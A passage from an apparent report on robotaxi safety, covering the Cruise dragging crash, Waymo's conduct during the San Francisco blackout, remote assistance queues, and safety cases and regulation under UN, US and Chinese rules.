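| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. The car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the woman landed in its lane. Its software had predicted her path and the Nissan's, but checked them only for conflicts with the car's path, not with each other. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, while she was crossing its lane. It did so because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for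 a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

After the impact, the car would either make an emergency stop where it was or pull over to the outermost lane, depending on the type of collision. The woman was so close to the car that its body partly hid her from the lidar, and the software estimated her position inaccurately. It therefore classified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify its position as a valid place to stop. It seems that either a correct collision type or a correct map would have kept the car still.

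One wheel then spun against the woman's leg. According to Luu, who published notes on the full report, the software misdiagnosed the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor and stopped the car before it had travelled the full 100 feet its program allowed. This error probably spared her worse injuries. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

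Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so by the definitions of ISO 21448 this was a functional insufficiency. Exponent's analysis has large redactions, and Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The speeds and times come from the car's own logs and cameras. The judgement that a human driver would also have hit the pedestrian is easier to dispute, because it rests on assumed reaction times.

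Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so even at the higher rate, the chance of at least one such collision by then was only about 40%. The imagined service of 10,000 robotaxis, driving 500 million miles a year, would have 5 to 50 such collisions a year. Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed still.

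### Staying put or pulling over

Koopman suspects that the quick pull-over was partly a reaction to public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had blocked traffic. He recommends that after any collision the car should wait briefly for a human to look at the scene. Waiting has its own risk, because somebody may run into the stationary car. If moving off would seriously injure anyone trapped under the car, waiting is safer when

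*probability that someone is trapped > risk of serious injury while waiting*

In the invented figures for the choice between lane and shoulder, stopping in the lane for a minute carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 on a motorway and 1 in a million on a quiet street. The car should therefore wait unless it is 99.99% sure that nobody is underneath on the motorway, or 99.9999% sure on the quiet street. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian can't justify either level of confidence. After a motorway collision between two cars, with no pedestrian recorded nearby, moving to the shoulder may well be safer.

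### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

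Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why some of its cars stopped in the road during the power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. As the outage went on, the city urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo resumed normal service by Sunday evening, the day after the power failed (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

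Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Even if only 1% of those crossings had involved a long wait, cars would have blocked junctions about 70 times. The company did not say how many requests its staff received or how long the delays lasted. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, which is plausible because human drivers were also stuck.

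Waymo has since started sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews, which more than 25,000 people had taken. The cars will send fewer requests to human staff, so they will block fewer junctions but also cross more of them without a human check. The safety of this change depends on how often staff had told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, and Waymo gave no figure for this.

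In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he would class a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right class, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

### Emergency vehicles, fast roads and railway crossings

Well before one of its cars hit the pedestrian, Cruise was in conflict with San Francisco over cars obstructing emergency crews, which Koopman says had happened numerous times. In August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and California's DMV then asked the company to halve its fleet. That month, the Los Angeles Times reported that a long line of Cruise cars had come to a standstill in the North Beach district. Koopman regards these incidents as ample warning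 that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

The harm stopped cars cause by blocking emergency vehicles is hard to find in crash statistics. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes and the patient dies, the death doesn't count against the fleet because the robotaxi didn't hit anyone. A fleet could have an excellent injury rate and still cause deaths like this. Researchers would need to match ambulance and fire-engine logs with the positions of stopped cars to find out whether this happens.

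On fast roads, a stopped car endangers the people behind it. In the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, a driver steering around a stopped Waymo car hit a pickup truck. If a lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 250 drivers must notice and avoid a car that stops there for ten minutes.

A car stopped on a railway crossing has no time to wait for help. If the warning lights start to flash 20 seconds before a train arrives, a car that has stopped on the tracks to ask for confirmation must get an answer and drive clear in that time, so even a one-minute backlog is too long. The car should therefore not enter the crossing until it has checked that there is room on the far side and that it can leave without anyone's help.

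### When a whole fleet stops

Cars that run the same software can all stop for the same reason, such as a power cut, a flood, a lost mobile network or a faulty map update. Risk figures for a single vehicle don't show this danger because they measure only how often one car stops.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis are always driving in a city with 5,000 blocks, and each one stops once every 1,000 hours and obstructs its block for ten minutes. If they stop independently, usually no block is obstructed at any given moment. A fire engine that drives 20 blocks has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of meeting an obstructed one.

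If a shared trigger instead stops all 1,000 cars together once in 1,000 hours, the stopping rate per car is the same as before. But if the company has 20 crews and each needs ten minutes to clear a car, clearing them all takes more than eight hours. Just after the trigger, the fire engine has only a 2% chance of travelling 20 blocks without meeting a stopped car. Averaged over all hours, its chance of meeting one is about nine times as high as with independent stops. The true increase in harm is probably larger, since an event that cuts the power or floods the streets also produces more emergency calls. The risk of delay would be lower on wide streets, where a fire engine can often get past one stationary car.

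Even a good stopping manoeuvre may fail when many cars attempt it. Kröger and Brettin analyse only private cars, but they warn that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. At San Francisco's blocked junctions, some Waymo cars were in the way of others, so the order in which the company freed them mattered. Smith thinks this is hard to manage if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that includes local officials and assumes that communications will be lost and retrieval crews overwhelmed.

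In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The requirement would at least make companies work out in advance how many cars they could clear in an hour.

### What a remote operator can do

A British paper from the same October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four types of remote work: disabling the automated driving feature, observing the fleet, giving information to a car that keeps driving itself, and driving the car from a distance. Waymo's confirmation checks are the third type, remote assistance.

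Under European rules, if a manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the car must let the operator see its interior and surroundings. Kröger and Brettin explain that under German and Swiss rules, the operator then checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and accepts one. In Germany, the operator can also suggest a different manoeuvre if a stationary car requests one, and the car carries it out if its own software accepts it. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

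The operator sees the scene mainly through the stopped car's sensors. If fog or a broken camera caused the stop, the operator sees the same fog or a blank screen. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, because the work alternates between long periods with little to do and sudden demands, perhaps from several cars at once. They think mistakes will become rarer with experience. Smith adds that the car's software may reject everything the operator suggests.

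In the Cruise crash, remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had moved off after less than two. They were hourly agents who monitored the fleet around the clock from a control room in Arizona (Fortune (2024)). One operator later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, so a car that had waited ten seconds might well have received an instruction to stay put. The staff also wrongly described the crash as a minor collision, and there is no sign that they called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the impact.

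Workload can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose ten operators support 500 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so that the team can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask more often than that, a queue forms, and the number of cars still moving settles at

*cars moving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between a car's requests*

| Driving time between a car's requests | Cars moving | Cars in the queue | Time in the queue |
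|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 490 | hardly any | a few seconds |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 90 | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 290 | 14.5 minutes |

In the last two rows, the operators are handling the remaining ten cars. The team copes well until demand exceeds its capacity, and then the wait grows from seconds to minutes. This would explain how Waymo's checks could work in smaller outages and fail in a large one. Doubling the staff to 20 would cut the longest wait in the table to two minutes, but a company would have to pay those people on ordinary days too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests make such delays worse than understaffing alone would.

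The UN's experts left remote assistance out of the first version of their rules and listed it for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The British paper suggests that new requirements might cover what a car does when expected help doesn't come. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on remote assistance, emergency crews and behaviour after a crash.

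### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Once a car has stopped, somebody has to decide what happens next, and how the car can leave depends partly on why it stopped. Kröger and Brettin group their nearly thirty causes of a stop into failures within the ODD, cases where the car reaches the ODD's limits, and events the designers did not consider. A car that stopped for heavy rain can continue when the rain ends, but a car with a failed power supply needs repair.

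The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or have it drive slowly to a better place. All three can be dangerous. If the radio link drops during the move, the car may end up in a worse position than before, and a faulty car may swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have become used to a stationary car may not expect it to move.

In the invented motorway example, waiting 40 minutes on the shoulder for a tow truck carries a 0.02% risk of serious injury, the same as driving back into traffic for 20 seconds on degraded sensors. The same wait in a traffic lane carries a 0.4% risk, so driving to the shoulder for 20 seconds on degraded sensors is far safer than staying. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may leave a car on a motorway shoulder even after the original problem has gone, because rejoining fast traffic is riskier than waiting. They also describe cases in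 which every option is unacceptable, which they say could create legal problems for the operator.

They found very little in the rules about any of this. European law requires confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone, but leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's manual. They found no provisions for a car whose fault nobody can fix on the spot, or for partial failures, such as a car that can still drive but has lost its backup power. A second British paper of October 2026 lists a similar gap in the new UN rules, which have no provisions for switching the system back on after a fault clears (GlobalAutoRegs).

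### Which stops must companies report?

The UN rules require manufacturers to report any failure by an ADS to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that this requirement doesn't cover stops in unsafe places. It also doesn't cover conflicts with other road users on the way to a stop. SAE's proposal kept the four circumstances in which a report is due (GlobalAutoRegs).

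SAE has a point about the wording, because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. One manufacturer might report every stop in a lane and another none, and a regulator could not compare their reports. But the narrow reading leaves out much of the harm. The Cruise car, for example, reached a stable stopped state 8.8 seconds after the impact. The injury would have made that crash reportable anyway, but a car that blocks a junction for half an hour without injuring anyone might never appear in the data. Defining unsafe places, such as railway crossings, junctions and motorway lanes, would answer SAE's objection better than leaving them out. The European Commission's October proposals include objective, measurable criteria for reportable events, and Britain has listed reporting after a stop among its open questions.

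Companies can also report an event but leave out the important part. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA, filed on 3 and 11 October, did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it by the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. California's DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

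A separate UN requirement forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that normal interaction is allowed even if others have to adjust their speed, as when a car joins from a slip road or waits to turn across traffic (GlobalAutoRegs). This protects cautious cars from unreasonable complaints, but it is less helpful for a car at a dark traffic signal, because the summary of the guidance gives no limit between a normal ten-second pause and an abnormal ten-minute one.

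Further draft guidance covers instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, such as an order to give way or move aside. The car needs a strategy for detecting and following these instructions, but the manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. In a power cut, officers direct traffic by hand at many junctions. If the cars need remote staff to understand the officers' hand signals, those requests join the same queue as requests about unlit traffic lights.

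### Stops per mile and time to clear

Stops per mile is the simplest measure of how often a fleet has problems, but a low figure can also mean that the cars drive on when they should stop. Time to clear measures how long each obstruction lasts. Kröger and Brettin cite Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who would judge whether a stopped state is acceptable by considering how often the car performs the stopping manoeuvre, how risky its position is and how quickly somebody resolves the stop.

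The table applies the invented risks per minute to three fleets that each drive 10 million miles.

| Fleet | Stops per million miles | Minutes to clear | Usual place | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | Lane of a quiet street | 0.006 |
| B | 100 | 2 | Kerb of a quiet street | 0.0002 |
| C | 100 | 2 | Motorway lane | 0.2 |

Fleet A has the fewest stops per mile but is 30 times as dangerous as fleet B. Fleets B and C are identical on both simple measures, yet C is 1,000 times as dangerous as B because of where its cars stop.

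Averages can also hide a fleet-wide failure. Suppose a company's cars make 1,000 ordinary stops in a year, each cleared in two minutes, and one power cut leaves 300 cars stopped for three hours. The median time to clear is still two minutes, and the mean is 43 minutes. A fire chief could not tell from either figure that 300 cars were stopped in the streets at the same time.

The European Commission has also proposed safety performance indicators, which include early warnings such as near misses. In a test on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs). Both indicators concern a moving car that gets too close to something, so neither would detect a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction with an ambulance behind it.

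## How a safety case joins the evidence

A company preparing to release a robotaxi will have crash counts, simulation results, track tests and records of injected faults. A safety case combines these in a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use, because none of them is enough on its own to show that. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear and railway engineers also write them.

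A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops safely if its main power supply fails". The evidence for that claim might be a report of 300 successful power-failure tests. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the tests resemble the power failures that happen on the road. Large claims depend on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with one claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

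### A small safety case for a robotaxi

The imagined service of 10,000 robotaxis drives 500 million miles a year on city streets. Suppose the top claim in its safety case is that the cars will cause at most 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles on these streets, slightly fewer than the 0.84 assumed earlier for a sober driver. The company divides this limit among three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Limit (deaths per 100 million miles) | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
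|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in familiar situations cause few deaths | 0.5 | Over 20 million rider-only miles, the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Deaths may not fall as much as injuries |
| Situations that nobody has recorded cause few deaths | 0.2 | The fleet meets a new type of situation only once in 250,000 miles | Nobody has measured how often a new type is deadly |
| Faults, and the stops that follow them, cause few deaths | 0.1 | The cars responded correctly to all 300 injected faults | Engineers injected only the faults they thought of |

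The first sub-claim has some margin. Average human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars reduced deaths by 80%, as they did injuries, they would cause 0.24 deaths over the same distance. They would stay within the limit as long as they reduced deaths by at least 58%.

The second is much weaker. The fleet meets a new type of situation 400 times in 100 million miles, so at most one in 2,000 of these encounters can be allowed to end in a death. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 such encounters without a death, or 1.5 billion miles of driving, so the company has to rely on judgement. If the true figure is one in 500, new situations alone cause 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, and the total rises to 1.4, which is worse than the average human driver.

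For the third, suppose a car has a fault that requires a stop once in 10,000 hours, or about 333 times in 100 million miles. The 300 successful tests suggest that the car misses fewer than 1% of these faults, or about three. If one in 50 missed faults and one in 10,000 successful stops kill somebody, the total is about 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Both fractions are also assumptions.

Another 20 million miles of ordinary driving would strengthen the first sub-claim but add little support for the second, where the case is most likely to fail. The main practical benefit of writing the argument down is that readers can see this.

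Because chances of error add up, engineers need about 98.3% confidence in each sub-claim to be 95% confident in all three. A full safety case can have hundreds of claims, and some may be wrong for the same reason. For example, the second and third sub-claims both rely on the cars' own logs, so both estimates will be too low if the software doesn't record events it fails to recognise.

### What the UN rules require

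The World Forum put almost the same technical requirements into two documents because each document falls under a different treaty. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the global regulation on 24 June 2026, and three abstained, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

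Neither document binds a manufacturer yet. Countries have until the end of January 2027 to object to Regulation 185, according to the UN treaty notice, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. Unless enough countries object, the regulation then takes effect at once, but a country may agree to the text and still delay applying it. The global regulation has been on the UN's register since June, but it has no legal force in a country until written into national law.

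*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft. From development until long after release, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks. Independent auditors inside and outside the company check the system periodically. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. The approval authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

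The safety case has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities. Each car also needs a data recorder that is protected against tampering and outputs data in a standard format, which would help investigators check a company's account of a crash.

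The draft sets requirements for behaviour. For example, the driving of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". But Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Two manufacturers could therefore submit safety cases with different limits on deaths, and an authority could accept both.

The drafters are still working out how authorities should check compliance. According to a British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UN's experts have written guidance on how to structure a safety case and what evidence to include. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so authorities could begin approving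 cars under the regulation before the guidance is final. The guidance can't fill gaps in the rules, because an earlier draft states that it introduces no new requirements (GlobalAutoRegs).

### UL 4600 and early warnings

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL, a safety organisation best known for certifying electrical products, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. It contains long lists of hazards, conditions and common mistakes that a safety case should cover, and manufacturers who follow it must normally address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists make it harder to forget a known danger, but they have gaps, as scenario catalogues do. The standard also requires someone independent to assess the case. It doesn't set an acceptable death rate or prescribe particular tests.

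UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to keep checking the case after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and engineers attach it to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, or the evidence for it is weaker than the engineers thought, even if nobody has been hurt.

If a fault requiring a stop occurs once in 10,000 hours, as assumed, the fleet should have about 32 such faults a week, since at 30 miles per hour it drives about 320,000 hours. The company could set the threshold at 45, which the count would exceed by chance in only about 1% of weeks. If a batch of bad connectors doubled the fault rate, the weekly count would rise to about 64, and the company would almost certainly notice within a week. The same change would add only half a death a year, an increase that an analysis of deaths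 could not detect for decades.

Indicators can also cover events that should never happen, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. One confirmed violation would have disproved a claim that Waymo's cars always stop for these buses.

Too many indicators cause a different problem, which is frequent false alarms. If a company tracks 100 indicators and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it will have one false alarm a week on average. Its engineers may then raise the thresholds or investigate alarms less promptly. Some indicators need outside data, such as complaints and police reports, because the cars' own logs omit anyone the cars never detected.

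The European Commission's October 2026 paper on these indicators proposed using them to support both safety cases and the monitoring that the UN rules require. The draft UN guidance also discusses them as part of monitoring. But a manufacturer will be able to monitor its cars in another way unless the experts amend the regulations.

### Self-certification in the United States

No federal authority in the United States approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate later and seek a recall. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which would be much harder to achieve with a rule that a car must be "free from unreasonable risk" than with a rule that it must have a brake pedal. Partly for this reason, Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy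 the UN text into its own regulations, even though the country voted for the text.

Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla did not request an exemption from the standards for the missing parts. Amazon's Zoox requested one for its own robotaxi without a steering wheel, and in July NHTSA approved a limited commercial service. Stan points out that self-certification is the normal American procedure, so the dispute is about whether it can cover a car without controls that the standards specify. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive.

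NHTSA's decision about the pedals and mirrors will provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives, because a car could have every part the standards require and still drive into floodwater. When Sidley wrote its analysis, before the June vote, no federal regulation covered the safety of automated driving systems. States fill part of this gap. For example, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways.

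Self-certification has advantages too. Companies don't have to wait for an authority to understand a new technology, and they still face recalls and lawsuits if they are wrong. Waymo built up the most informative safety record of any fleet under this system, but that record is evidence only about its own cars. Under the same federal rules, a less careful company could have carried passengers before anyone knew how safe its cars were.

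In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA's planned guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, but companies will not have to follow it.

### Fixed tests in China

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 automated driving systems, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes three checks: an assessment of the company's capabilities, a review of its safety case, and confirmatory tests.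 A Chinese delegate told a UN working group in January 2026 that the national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detail.

The largest difference is a standard set of test scenarios. If every car takes the same tests, an authority can compare the results, and its staff need less expertise to recognise a failure. But companies can tune their software to scenarios they know in advance, and a car that passes every one may still fail in a slightly different situation, so reviewing the safety case remains important.

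China's industry ministry is still working on supporting standards for test methods and for exchanging data on safety incidents, according to 唐 and 周 (2026), in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. They add that two level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025, before the standard existed.

| | UN Regulation 185 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before release | An approval authority | The manufacturer | The government |
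| Main evidence on how the car drives | Safety case, audits and tests | None required by federal standards | Safety case, company assessment and standard tests |
| Status in November 2026 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | In force | Mandatory for new types from July 2027 |

### Three objections to safety cases

A company that has spent billions on a car has much more reason to look for evidence that the car is safe than for evidence that it isn't. This can distort a safety case without anyone lying. If engineers analyse the same data in five ways, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous car, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass it. The company may then believe that this analysis was the right one.

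Industry also influences the rules. Eighteen vehicle manufacturers, including BYD and Xiaomi, helped draft the Chinese standard, as did companies belonging to Huawei and Baidu.

The usual argument for letting a company write its own safety case is that nobody else knows the car well enough, and that outsiders can check the case by trying to disprove it. The company can also commit to its method of analysis before it sees the data. Confirmatory tests chosen by the authority help mainly with frequent failures. If a car fails in one in ten cases of some scenario, 20 unannounced tests have an 88% chance of revealing the fault, but only a 2% chance if it fails in one case in 1,000.

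The people who assess the case may also lack the expertise to find its flaws. A Japanese paper of October 2026 warned that when a single neural network does all the driving, it is hard to see how the network reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor who can't inspect the network's reasoning has to rely on test results, most of which come from the manufacturer.

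Mutual recognition makes uneven expertise among authorities a more serious problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records Switzerland asking whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities apply to countries that only receive an approval. Britain's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. The other countries therefore depend on that authority's skill, and a manufacturer might apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment.

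Assessors who couldn't build a self-driving car can still ask what result would have shown a claim to be false, and whether anyone looked for it. In the small safety case, asking this would quickly reveal the missing evidence about new situations. Authorities can also hire specialists and learn from each other, and a UN workshop for this purpose first met on 15 October 2026. These measures should narrow the gap in expertise, but a company will probably always know more about its software than the authority does.

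The third objection is that a safety case can look complete while its numbers are weak. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, not long after its safety case was finished. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case was badly flawed, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying history must be safe. They had treated the case as paperwork instead of searching for dangers, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

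As with a bad software update, even a small chance of such a mistake can outweigh the rest of the calculation. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the robotaxi case is sound and the cars cause 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. If there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious error and the true rate is 50, the expected rate is

*0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.29*

This is higher than the average human rate of 1.2, even though the assessor is almost certain that the cars are safer. An independent emergency braking system or a small first fleet would limit the harm from an undiscovered error.

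Defenders of safety cases can fairly say that a safety case doesn't create the weak numbers in it. A company without one would still be guessing how often new situations kill people, but nobody outside the company would know. Weak numbers are a good reason to require a source and a confidence level for every number, and to recalculate the top claim with worse values, but they don't justify accepting test results without an argument connecting them to safety.

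### What a regulator can do after release

Once the cars are on the road, the regulator can compare the safety case with what happens. If the claimed rate of 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles is right, the expected number of deaths in the first year is four, and the chance of nine or more is 2%. If the cars are twice as dangerous as average human drivers, that chance is 85%. The regulator could announce before release that it will reject the claim if there are nine or more deaths in the first year.

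The regulator should also set thresholds for injuries, faults and dangerous behaviour, so that it can detect a problem much sooner than if it waited for nine deaths. It can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by approving a small fleet first. If the cars turn out to be ten times as deadly as claimed, a fleet of 10,000 would kill 40 people a year, while a fleet of 500 would kill two.

After release, the regulator can also get evidence from sources the company doesn't control, such as police officers, ambulance crews and schools. It can respond more precisely by barring cars only from the kinds of road where they have failed, which it could only guess at before release.

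Software updates complicate a safety case because it describes a particular version of the software. A UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles treats every retrained model as a new version that needs new validation and assessment (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating how companies collect data, develop models and control changes, partly to avoid requiring a new approval for each model update. That would let companies correct faults faster. But while good procedures make a bad update less likely, they don't show that a particular update is safe, so the regulator would depend more on monitoring to find the bad ones.

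Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results. By the time an indicator crosses its threshold, passengers and investors want the service to continue, and the company's engineers can usually find a reason why the latest incident was unusual. A breach is harder to dismiss if the threshold was agreed before release, along with a consequence such as a smaller fleet or a lower speed limit.
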